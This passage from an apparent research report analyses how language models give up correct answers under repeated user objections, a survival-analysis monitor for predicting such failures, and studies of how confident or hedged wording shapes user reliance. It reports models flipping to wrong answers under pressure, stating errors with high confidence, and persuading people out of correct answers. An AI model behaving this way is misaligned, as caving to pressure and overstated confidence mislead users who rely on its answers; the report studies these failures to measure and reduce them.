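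The researchers analyzed 36,951 turns from nine language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each conversation began with a right answer, followed by up to eight objections in random order. The survival models predict failure from the question's subject and difficulty, which language model is answering, the length of the user's message and three measures of "drift". Prompt-to-prompt drift is the difference in meaning between the user's current and previous messages, as measured by a program that converts text to numbers. Cumulative drift is the sum of those differences so far. The third measure compares the new message with the whole conversation.

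At each turn, their monitor estimates the chance that the model will give its first wrong answer within the next two turns:

$$\text{risk}(t) = 1 - \frac{S(t+2)}{S(t)}$$

With the hazards above, the risk after the first objection is 1 − 0.68/0.95, or about 0.28. The monitor raises an alert if the risk exceeds a threshold chosen using the training data.

| Result on 140 test conversations | Survival monitor | Drift threshold alone |
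|---|---|---|
| Failing conversations with an alert before the failure (of 88) | 76% | 62% |
| Sound conversations with an alert (of 52) | 19% | 32% |
| Average turn of the first alert in failing conversations | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The monitor's correct warnings came a median of two turns before the first wrong answer. This would leave time to check an answer or start a new conversation.

It may not work as well in practice. The users' messages came from eight fixed templates, so drift between prompts mostly reflects which template followed which. A few effective objections may therefore explain the researchers' conclusion that abrupt changes of meaning are "catastrophic". A real user who changes the subject would also produce a lot of drift without putting any pressure on the model.

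The finding that cumulative drift protects against failure is even less certain. Cumulative drift can only grow, so a conversation that lasts eight turns will usually have more of it than one that fails at turn 2. Long survival would then cause high cumulative drift, not the other way around. This is a serious problem for the survival models behind the monitor, because they use drift totals for each conversation.

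Li, Krishnan and Padman also found this pattern with the Cox model, which compares conversations at the same turn and so avoids the most obvious version of the problem. But conversations that have already survived sharp changes may simply be about questions the model knows well. They also describe their high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, which seems inconsistent with a protective effect. That description is probably a mistake. The group's median survival varies with the statistical model used, as it would if they had grouped conversations by predicted risk.

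The drift totals may also have contained information about how long each conversation would last. One version of the survival model has a Brier score of 0.000 at turn 8, which would mean it predicted every outcome correctly and with complete certainty. A score that good usually comes from a scoring error or from using information from later turns. If the monitor's test had the same problem, its 76% is too high. To settle this, the test would have to use only what was known at each turn.

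### When few conversations fail

In the test, 63% of the conversations failed, and about 87% of those with an alert were failing ones. That percentage depends heavily on how common failures are. If a share $\pi$ of conversations fail, and the monitor flags a share $d$ of failing conversations and a share $f$ of sound ones, the share of flagged conversations that will fail is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

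With $d$ at 76% and $f$ at 19%, 1,000 conversations would give these results:

| Conversations that fail | Failing, with alert | Sound, with alert | Alerted conversations that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 479 | 70 | 87% |
| 52% | 395 | 91 | 81% |
| 5% | 38 | 181 | 17% |
| 1% | 8 | 188 | 4% |

When 5% of conversations fail, five of every six alerted conversations are sound. Users would probably learn to ignore such a monitor.

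A failure rate of 5% is realistic. In the same authors' study of reasoning models, 33 of 578 conversations with GPT-5.1 contained a wrong answer after the first answer, as did 30 of 621 with GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open model. For Claude 4.5, it was 347 of 664, or 52%. Each conversation included eight objections, far more than most real users make.

The 17% is uncertain because the 19% false-alarm rate comes from only 52 sound conversations. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 8% to 30%, which would put the share of alerted conversations that fail anywhere between 12% and 33%. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more failures. Li, Krishnan and Padman chose their threshold on data in which failures were common, so anyone using the monitor elsewhere would have to choose it again.

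### Combining predicted errors with confidence

The survival monitor predicts errors, not overconfidence. To detect a gap, a system has to compare the monitor's estimate with the model's stated confidence.

The monitor's survival probability applies only to answers that were right at first, so it has to be multiplied by the model's initial accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly at first, and each correct answer has a 68% chance of surviving three objections. After the third objection, at least 0.80 × 0.68, or about 54%, of its answers will be right. The estimated gap is then at most 0.31 if the model's average stated confidence is 0.85, and at most 0.06 if its confidence has fallen to 0.60.

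These are upper limits because survival analysis of the first error does not account for a model returning to the right answer after a mistake. GPT-5.1 did so in at least 24 of the 33 conversations in which it gave a wrong answer. Someone monitoring many conversations could average the estimated gaps at each turn and apply the cumulative-sum test to the averages, but the result would be only as reliable as the estimates.

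A user's rejection of an answer is another signal, but it comes later. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) uses it to estimate which earlier message the assistant misread, so that the assistant can correct that mistake without starting over. The method depends on the rejection, so it can't warn a user who has accepted a wrong answer.

Risk over time also differs between models. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied survival analysis to 84,540 runs of a test based on the Stanford marshmallow experiment. At each of up to 20 steps, a model could take one marshmallow or keep waiting for two. The researchers modeled the hazard as

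$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + \mathbf{X}_i^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the baseline risk at step $t$, $\mathbf{X}_i$ describes the model and the experimental conditions, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ gives their effects. In 17.6% of runs, the model took the marshmallow early. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly constant risk, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to give in at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B had one peak early and another late. Telling a model to act as a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of giving in at any step by 8.65.

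Taking the marshmallow breaks a commitment, but the rules allow it and it isn't a wrong answer, so these risk curves can't predict factual errors. They do suggest that a monitor needs a separate curve for each model, because a curve fitted to Gemini's early failures would place the risk too early for Llama, which fails late.

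## How confident wording changes what people accept

Most people who use a chat assistant have no tool for detecting its errors. They see only the reply, and they decide whether to check it partly by how sure it sounds. If the assistant's answers get worse but still sound sure, the wording gives people no reason to check more often.

Suppose a user of the assistant in the four-turn example checks an answer only when the assistant sounds less than 70% sure. For simplicity, suppose also that every answer has the average confidence for its turn, and that the user catches every mistake in the answers they check.

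| Turn | Confidence | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | Wrong answers accepted if confidence matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 42 | 0 |

The user checks no answers because the model's confidence never falls below 0.80. Of the 100 answers accepted at each turn, 22 are wrong at turn 1 and 40 at turn 3. If confidence had fallen to 0.60 along with accuracy, the user would have checked every answer at turn 3 and caught all 40 mistakes.

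The user's rule is sensible. If a wrong answer costs $L$, a check costs $c$, and the answer has probability $p$ of being right, checking is worthwhile when $(1-p)L > c$, or

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

A confidence threshold of 0.70 suits someone who loses ten minutes to a wrong answer and needs three minutes to check one. At turn 1, this person would lose 220 minutes by accepting 100 answers unchecked and would spend 300 minutes checking them all, so accepting them is the better choice. At turn 3, they would lose 400 minutes by accepting 100 answers, while checking them would still take 300. Following the same threshold now wastes 100 minutes because the confidence it depends on is wrong.

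People's thresholds for accepting an answer vary with the stakes. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 11% said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. The paper also cites a survey by the consulting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content. A user who accepts every answer will accept the wrong ones however the assistant words them.

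### An experiment with "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedging changes what people accept. The researchers asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these from Microsoft Copilot's real answers, and four of the eight were wrong.

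One group saw only AI answers without hedges. In two other groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The last group saw no AI answers, so its "agreement" is how often people reached the AI's answer on their own.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Searched the web themselves |
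|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6.1 points and raised accuracy by 8.9 points. Both changes were statistically significant, but the smaller changes with impersonal hedges were not. Participants in the first-person group also reported doing their own web search more often for hedged answers (34.1%) than for the others (23.0%). One of them wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

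Having an AI answer at all made a much bigger difference. Almost everyone who saw no AI answer searched the web, compared with about a fifth of people who saw plain answers. The group with no AI was also the most accurate.

Because the researchers placed the hedges at random, the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. Hedging probably raised accuracy because it made participants rely less on the search engine. Almost anything that did so would have helped, since the search engine was right only half the time, while people without it were right 74.2% of the time.

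The same hedges might do harm if the assistant were more accurate. When the AI was wrong, participants in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time without a hedge and 52.0% with one, a gain of 8.4 points. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.0 points. If the AI's accuracy is $a$, the average effect of a hedge is

$$8.4(1-a) - 3.0a$$

This is positive only when $a$ is below about 74%. In the four-turn example, hedging every answer would lose about half a point at turn 1 and gain about 1.6 points at turn 3. For impersonal hedges, the break-even accuracy is about 57%. These figures come from an exploratory analysis and are imprecise, but they suggest that adding "I'm not sure" to every reply is a poor remedy. Hedging helps most at the turns where the answers have become worse.

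### What models know and what people think they know

Hedges should be more useful if they follow the model's own confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Their 301 participants read a model's explanation, then estimated the probability that its answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

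People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates had an AUROC of 0.589 to 0.602, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities had an AUROC of 0.746 to 0.781, so they contained useful information about the models' mistakes that didn't reach the reader.

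In a second experiment, the explanations described the model as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" and came in three lengths. Participants' confidence closely followed the wording, but it also rose with length. They trusted long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and had the least confidence in a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The extra text didn't help them spot mistakes. AUROC, which measures how well their confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentences.

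Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant that hedges when it is unsure, by keeping only the trials in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

This is probably because the participants knew too little to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people could look up the answer. Honest wording can help users see which answers to doubt, but it reduces errors only if they have a better way to find the answer.

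### Why the same phrase means different things to different readers

A model can be well calibrated in numbers and still mislead people in words, because readers have to convert the words back into probabilities. If reader $r$ takes the phrase $w$ to mean a probability $m_r(w)$, the phrase is calibrated for that reader when

$$P(\text{correct} \mid w) = m_r(w)$$

Two readers who take different probabilities from the same phrase can't both satisfy this equation.

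In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) say a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70% confidence. Suppose a model uses "I believe" whenever it is 50% sure, and half of those answers are right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. If two readers check any answer they think is less than 70% likely to be right, the one who takes the phrase to mean 30% checks every answer, while the one who takes it to mean 70% accepts them all, including the half that are wrong.

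To find out how people read such phrases, Tao and colleagues collected 10,000 sentences from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Five online workers rated how confident each sentence sounded, from 0 to 100. For each intended level of confidence, the researchers averaged the ratings of the most reliable workers and discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from that average, so the finished dataset probably understates how much readers disagree.

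Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings were kept. Roughly two thirds would have been kept if everyone had rated like the reliable workers. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others may reflect real differences in how people read the sentences. The instructions also included sample scores, such as 60 for a sentence with "I believe", which would have made the ratings more similar.

Models also rate the phrases somewhat differently from people. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to score the sentences, its scores were typically about 14 points away from the average human rating, compared with about 7 for a small model trained on human ratings. An assistant that is 70% sure and uses words it would score at 70 could therefore give a typical reader a noticeably different impression. *"Very Likely" Means "Uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models differ from people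 in how they express uncertainty in words.

Phrases that seem similar can differ greatly in how often people rely on them. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants relied on answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time, although many people would consider the two equivalent. The rates were 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". These percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the true difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" could be much smaller or larger than 32 points.

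### Differences between languages

Hedging conventions vary between languages, and an assistant that follows them can still mislead. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and include a phrase expressing their level of confidence. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak, such as "I think". Strong phrases made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. These differences broadly match how speakers of these languages write.

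To test whether more hedging makes Japanese users more cautious, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese and gave them hard geography questions in English and in their other language. Participants saw only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer.

The Japanese speakers relied on answers more often in Japanese than in English, however confident the wording. This may be because hedges are so common in Japanese that readers discount them. A bilingual person may therefore check an answer that says "I think" in English but accept its translation in Japanese.

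Rathi and colleagues measured risk by multiplying how often people relied on strong phrases by how often the model was wrong when it used them. The results for GPT-4o are below.

| Language | People relied on strong phrases | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.34% | 11.26% | 7.47% |
| French | 54.54% | 15.97% | 8.71% |
| German | 61.90% | 15.42% | 9.55% |
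| Japanese | 78.91% | 14.85% | 11.72% |

The risk in Japanese is about 1.6 times the risk in English, and the model's errors account for more of the difference than readers' reliance does. GPT-4o was wrong 1.32 times as often when it used strong phrases in Japanese, while people relied on those phrases 1.19 times as often. The English figure is an average over all the bilingual groups, so the comparison is not purely between the same people in two languages.

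These percentages apply only to strongly worded answers. Since 42% of GPT-4o's English answers were strongly worded, people would rely on a strongly worded mistake in about 3% of all its English answers. In German, the figure would be about 5%.

Leaving such phrases out doesn't make users more careful, because people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones.

### When hedging misses errors or costs good answers

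Checking only the hedged answers works badly if the assistant rarely hedges its mistakes. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that about 44% of models' answers were wrong, and that the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A user who checked every hedged answer would check about 17% of all answers and find about a quarter of the mistakes, but 40.2% of the unchecked answers would be wrong. *MRI-Eval* (2026), which tests knowledge of MRI physics and scanners, found no reliable relationship between hedging and errors in 5,460 free-text responses from four models.

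Instructions can make some models' wording a much better guide to whether their answers are correct. When Tao and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge if it was uncertain, the AUROC of its wording on a set of hard factual questions rose from 0.62 to 0.82. For GPT-5, with reasoning set to the minimum, it rose only from 0.50 to 0.53.

Even when an AI's hedges are fairly accurate, they can stop people from accepting about as many correct responses as wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted an AI's work at each turn of a shared task. In one condition, the AI hedged when it was internally uncertain, and 69% of the turns it hedged were wrong. Hedging lowered acceptance of those wrong turns from 57% to 41%, but it also lowered acceptance of the hedged turns that were correct from 87% to 49%.

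Out of 100 hedged turns, 69 would be wrong and 31 correct. The hedges would stop people accepting about 11 of the wrong turns and 11 or 12 of the correct ones, so people would lose roughly one correct answer for every wrong one they avoided. The differences were not statistically significant, so this is only a rough estimate. In another condition, the researchers hedged only turns they knew were wrong, and acceptance of correct turns barely changed (79% to 74%, also not significant).

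No real assistant can hedge that precisely. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that confidence usually separates right from wrong factual answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. In one of its examples, lowering the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers. Users face the same trade-off if they reject whatever sounds doubtful. Checking those answers instead takes time but lets them keep the good ones.

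Hedging may also increase trust. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Xu, Song and Lee in which people trusted the model most when it expressed medium uncertainty. A moderate hedge may make an assistant seem careful or honest. A few participants in the medical experiment suspected this, including one who thought the system hedged "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful".

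If this effect is general, an assistant that moved from "definitely" to "probably" as its answers got worse could gain trust when it should lose it. But the other results don't show such a peak. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while impersonal hedges had no significant effect. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people also relied much more on answers with strong phrases than on answers with weak ones. Trust and reliance may respond differently to hedging, since people can like a cautious assistant and still check its answers.

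### From single answers to long conversations

Most of these studies used single answers. Participants in the medical, multiple-choice and trivia experiments saw a series of separate questions and never replied to the assistant. The workers who rated hedging phrases read isolated sentences. Only *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* measured acceptance from turn to turn within a shared task.

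The basic effect of wording probably carries over to conversation, because users still have to decide whether to accept each reply. Length may matter even more in a conversation. Laban and Hayashi found that models' attempts at a task grew longer as the conversation went on. If users also trust longer replies more in that setting, their confidence could rise as the answers get worse, even if the assistant's tone never changes.

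These effects may not be the same size in a conversation like the leap-year one. By the fourth turn, the user has already seen the assistant say "definitely" about the opposite answer, which could make the second "definitely" less convincing. But the new answer agrees with the user's own objection, which could make it more convincing. Experiments with unrelated questions can't show which effect is stronger.

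A hedge may also have more effect after three confident replies than in a conversation full of hedges. Researchers could test this by showing people the same hedged reply at the end of different conversations and recording whether they check it.

The checking example also assumes the user keeps the same threshold throughout. A user who noticed the mistakes at turn 3 might start checking everything at turn 4, however sure the assistant sounded.

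## Whether people notice that an assistant has become unreliable

A user can start checking more carefully at turn 4 only if something has shown them that the answers at turn 3 were bad. One view is that people learn from experience which advisers to trust, even when nobody tells them who was right. Another is that they learn this only if someone gives them the right answers, which people who ask an assistant for help usually don't have.

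### Learning whom to trust without an answer key

The first view draws mostly on research about human advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, showed 46 people two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and asked which box had more. Participants then heard the opinion of one of four advisers (photographs with recorded voices) and could revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. One adviser in each pair sounded sure only when right, while the other's confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

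Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The other half never learned which answers were right, but the more accurate and better calibrated advisers still influenced them more. Their ratings of the advisers showed the same pattern, though the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

Pescetelli and Yeung think that people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. If you are certain of an answer and an adviser disagrees, the adviser is probably wrong. Even agreement alone is informative. Suppose a user is right with probability $a$ on two-option questions, an adviser is right with probability $b$, and their errors are independent. Then

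$$P(\text{agree}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b) = (1-a) + (2a-1)b$$

The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time. A participant would then agree with the better advisers on 62% of questions and the worse ones on 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore becomes an 8-point difference in agreement, which takes a lot of experience to notice. Each participant heard each adviser 100 times. For a user who is right only half the time, $2a-1$ is zero and agreement gives no information about the adviser's accuracy.

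Judging an adviser by agreement also fails when the adviser shares the user's mistakes, because the two then agree on wrong answers and the adviser looks better than it is. The problem is worse when an assistant gives in to objections. In the leap-year conversation, the assistant became wrong when it accepted the user's view, so a user who judged it by agreement would trust it more afterwards.

### Five conversations with the same adviser

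In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can learn that a language model is unreliable. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, each in a separate conversation of up to five minutes, and could change their answer after each conversation.

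The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth) instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how many participants agreed with the adviser at the end of that conversation.

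| Experiment | Told the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and they followed the always-right adviser significantly more often than the never-right one. In Experiment 2, which gave no such feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. But the two experiments took place at different times, and the fifth question was always one the participant was very unsure about, which made persuasion easy.

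Experiment 3 addressed both problems. The researchers assigned feedback at random, and for the fifth question they used the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser's record again mattered only when participants received feedback. Without feedback, the never-right adviser did slightly better than the always-right one, but the difference was not significant.

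Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line recommendation from the assistant. These recommendations persuaded fewer people than conversations did, but the assistant's track record affected people similarly. With feedback, 25% followed the always-right assistant and 6% followed the never-right one, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback. People may therefore simply learn that a source tends to be right or wrong, whether or not they have talked with it.

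Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones. A perfect record helped the AI advisers much more than the human ones, for whom the small benefit was not statistically significant. Participants also trusted the AI from the beginning. When it disagreed with them in the first conversation, it persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. Everyone in this experiment received feedback, so the finding that people don't learn without it comes only from the earlier experiments, whose participants were all students at one American university.

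In the fifth conversation of Experiment 3, the adviser was wrong, and 67% of the participants who had received feedback let it talk them out of a correct answer, presumably because it had been right four times before. Only 38% followed the same adviser when they had not learned how good its record was. With about 50 people in each group, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the closest the experiments come to an assistant that becomes unreliable, and feedback made people more vulnerable to it. Although a track record helps people avoid an assistant that has always been bad, it can mislead them about one that has only just become bad.

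The adviser's reliability also varied across conversations about separate questions, not within a single conversation. When an assistant gets worse between turns 1 and 5, the user can sometimes compare its later answers with its earlier ones. A contradiction might reveal the problem, or the good early answers might make the later ones more believable. Jones and colleagues' results can't show which is more common.

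### Why the two sets of results differ

In the first four conversations, Jones and colleagues used two questions that the participant had confidently answered correctly and two that they had confidently answered incorrectly. The always-right adviser agreed with the participant on the first pair, and the never-right adviser agreed on the second. Both advisers therefore agreed with the participant half the time, and the participant's confidence did not help tell them apart. This is the case where $a$ is one half and agreement carries no information.

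The experiments therefore don't contradict Pescetelli and Yeung. They show that people fail to learn when they don't know enough to judge the answers themselves. This situation may be common, since people often ask an assistant about things they don't know. The participants' own confidence wasn't much help in general either, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

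Even so, participants resisted false claims more than true ones. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, the never-right adviser persuaded them 53% of the time when it disagreed with them, and the always-right adviser 83%. But they were no more wary of the never-right adviser by the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

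Feedback did not fully solve this problem, because many participants still relied on an adviser they did not trust. In Experiment 1, participants rated the never-right adviser's reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% accepted its final answer.

### How many mistakes it takes

Real assistants lose only part of their accuracy. In the four-turn example from the start of the report, accuracy fell from 78% to 60%, which is hard to notice even with perfect feedback. A user who checked five answers at 60% accuracy would find at most one mistake about a third of the time, and they would expect about one mistake in five at 78%. They would need to check roughly 40 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

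Mistakes are more informative when the assistant sounded sure. If a calibrated assistant gives two answers at 95% confidence, the chance that both are wrong is about 1 in 400 if the errors are independent. A user who pays attention to confident mistakes could therefore notice a gap between confidence and correctness much sooner than one who only counts mistakes.

People react strongly to confident mistakes once they know about them. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants played a betting game with a simulated AI. For each of 60 questions, they saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then found out whether they were correct. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

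Normally the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide to which answers were right. For one group, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with 70–100% confidence, then returned to normal. This group bet an average of about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for a group that saw no such mistakes. They were also less accurate at judging whether the AI's answers were right (78%, compared with 89%).

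A second experiment varied the number of confident mistakes:

| Confident mistakes | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

A single mistake had no significant effect on bets, but after five mistakes, bets showed no sign of recovering even 25 questions later. By then, participants in that group were judging the AI's answers almost as well as those who had seen no confident mistakes (90% correct, compared with 92%), but they still bet less, which cost them money.

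The loss of trust also spread to other subjects. When the AI made confident mistakes only in math or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Correct answers given with very low confidence reduced trust less than confident mistakes did.

Some of this reaction is reasonable. If the AI were calibrated, five wrong answers in a row at about 85% confidence would happen less than once in 10,000 times, so participants had good reason to think its confidence no longer meant anything. The bets are also an imperfect measure of trust, because participants were betting on their own judgment and could bet heavily that the AI was wrong. A smaller bet may mean they no longer knew how to interpret its confidence.

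Dhuliawala and colleagues told participants the correct answer after every question, so their results show how people react to confident mistakes but not whether they would notice them unaided. Trust was slow to recover after the AI improved. This is low temporal specificity, whereas users need trust that adjusts quickly when an assistant's reliability changes during a conversation.

### What people do in real conversations

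Outside the laboratory, people question a substantial minority of answers. Biswas and Lin analyzed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chats, where an exchange is an assistant's reply and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of these, the user either checked the reply by asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", or challenged it by disputing the answer or offering another.

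Expressions of uncertainty made little difference to how users responded. When a reply contained one, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher, after adjusting for topic, model and reply length. The ratio of checking to challenging was therefore 6% higher. In technical help it was 26% higher, perhaps because a hedge about a software fault prompts a diagnostic question.

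Users challenged a reply 24.6 percentage points more often right after a challenge than right after accepting an answer, mostly because some conversations contained more disputes throughout. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the exchanges within each conversation, a difference of 18.3 points remained. Only about 6 points therefore depend on the order. Those points could reflect people becoming warier after catching a mistake, but some may come from users repeating an objection that the assistant had not resolved.

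The transcripts don't show whether the answers were right, so a rate of 28.7% could be too high or too low. Users did well if most of the answers they questioned were wrong, but they could also have reached the same rate by questioning answers at random. The transcripts also don't record private doubts, clicks on sources or searches in another window. The analysis includes only replies that received a response, so it leaves out users who lost trust and left.

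The labels are also uncertain. A language model assigned them, and one person reviewed 200 examples each of checking and challenging, agreeing with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. That review can't show how many cases the model missed.

### What a challenge tells the user

"Are you sure?" is an easy check, but its value depends on how the assistant responds to pressure. The flip rates from Geng and colleagues' problems about cause and effect show how much a user can learn from it. With $A$, $b$ and $g$ again standing for initial accuracy, the bad flip rate and the good flip rate,

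$$P(\text{first answer right} \mid \text{flip}) = \frac{Ab}{Ab + (1-A)g}$$

For GPT-5.2, the top of the fraction is 0.878 × 0.127, or about 0.112, and the bottom adds 0.122 × 0.649, or about 0.079. The result is about 0.585. The calculation is easier to follow with the numbers of problems that the published percentages imply:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right, of 304 | 267 | 294 |
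| Right answers abandoned | 34 | 221 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 24 | 10 |
| First answer right when the model flips | 34 of 58 (58.6%) | 221 of 231 (95.7%) |
| First answer right when the model holds firm | 233 of 246 (94.7%) | 73 of 73 (100%) |

When GPT-5.2 changes its answer, the chance that its first answer was right falls from 88% to 59%. The change is a useful warning, but the first answer is still more likely to be right. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes its answer, the chance falls only from 96.7% to 95.7%, so the user learns almost nothing from the change, and a user who accepts the new answer will nearly always be wrong.

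Sonnet's figure depends on only ten wrong first answers. If there had been twenty, with the same flip rates, its first answer would still have been right in about 91% of flips. The finding that it corrects every mistake is much less certain, because ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true correction rate as low as about 70%.

The figures also depend on how hard the questions are. A flip multiplies the odds that the first answer was right by $b/g$, which is about 0.20 for GPT-5.2 and 0.75 for Sonnet. If Sonnet's first answers were right only half the time and its flip rates stayed the same, its first answer would be right about 43% of the time after a flip, and the new answer would be slightly more likely to be right. The flip rates would probably change too, since models tend to change their answers more readily on questions that are hard for them. These problems had only two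 possible verdicts, and with more options the old and new answers could both be wrong.

Challenging an answer, the usual way to check it, can therefore create the mismatch between confidence and correctness that it is supposed to detect. A careful user who challenged every answer from Sonnet and accepted whatever came back would end up with mostly wrong answers, which might sound no less sure than the first ones.

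Users would do better to treat a changed answer as a reason to check another source. With GPT-5.2, a user who looked up only the 58 answers that changed would find 24 of its 37 original mistakes. With Sonnet, they would have to look up 231 of the 304 answers to find ten mistakes, which is hardly better than checking everything.

### Labels, questions and sources

An interface could help by showing the assistant's confidence separately from its wording. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such factuality indicators on 5,151 American adults who use AI. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, math or medicine. Depending on the group, the answer came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage, source icons, sources combined with confident or doubtful wording, or no indicator.

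The effects were small. People shown high confidence rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. The answer's correctness changed ratings by almost exactly the same amount, even though one wrong answer recommended a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times the usual one. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, and trust in the chatbot fell most after confident mistakes.

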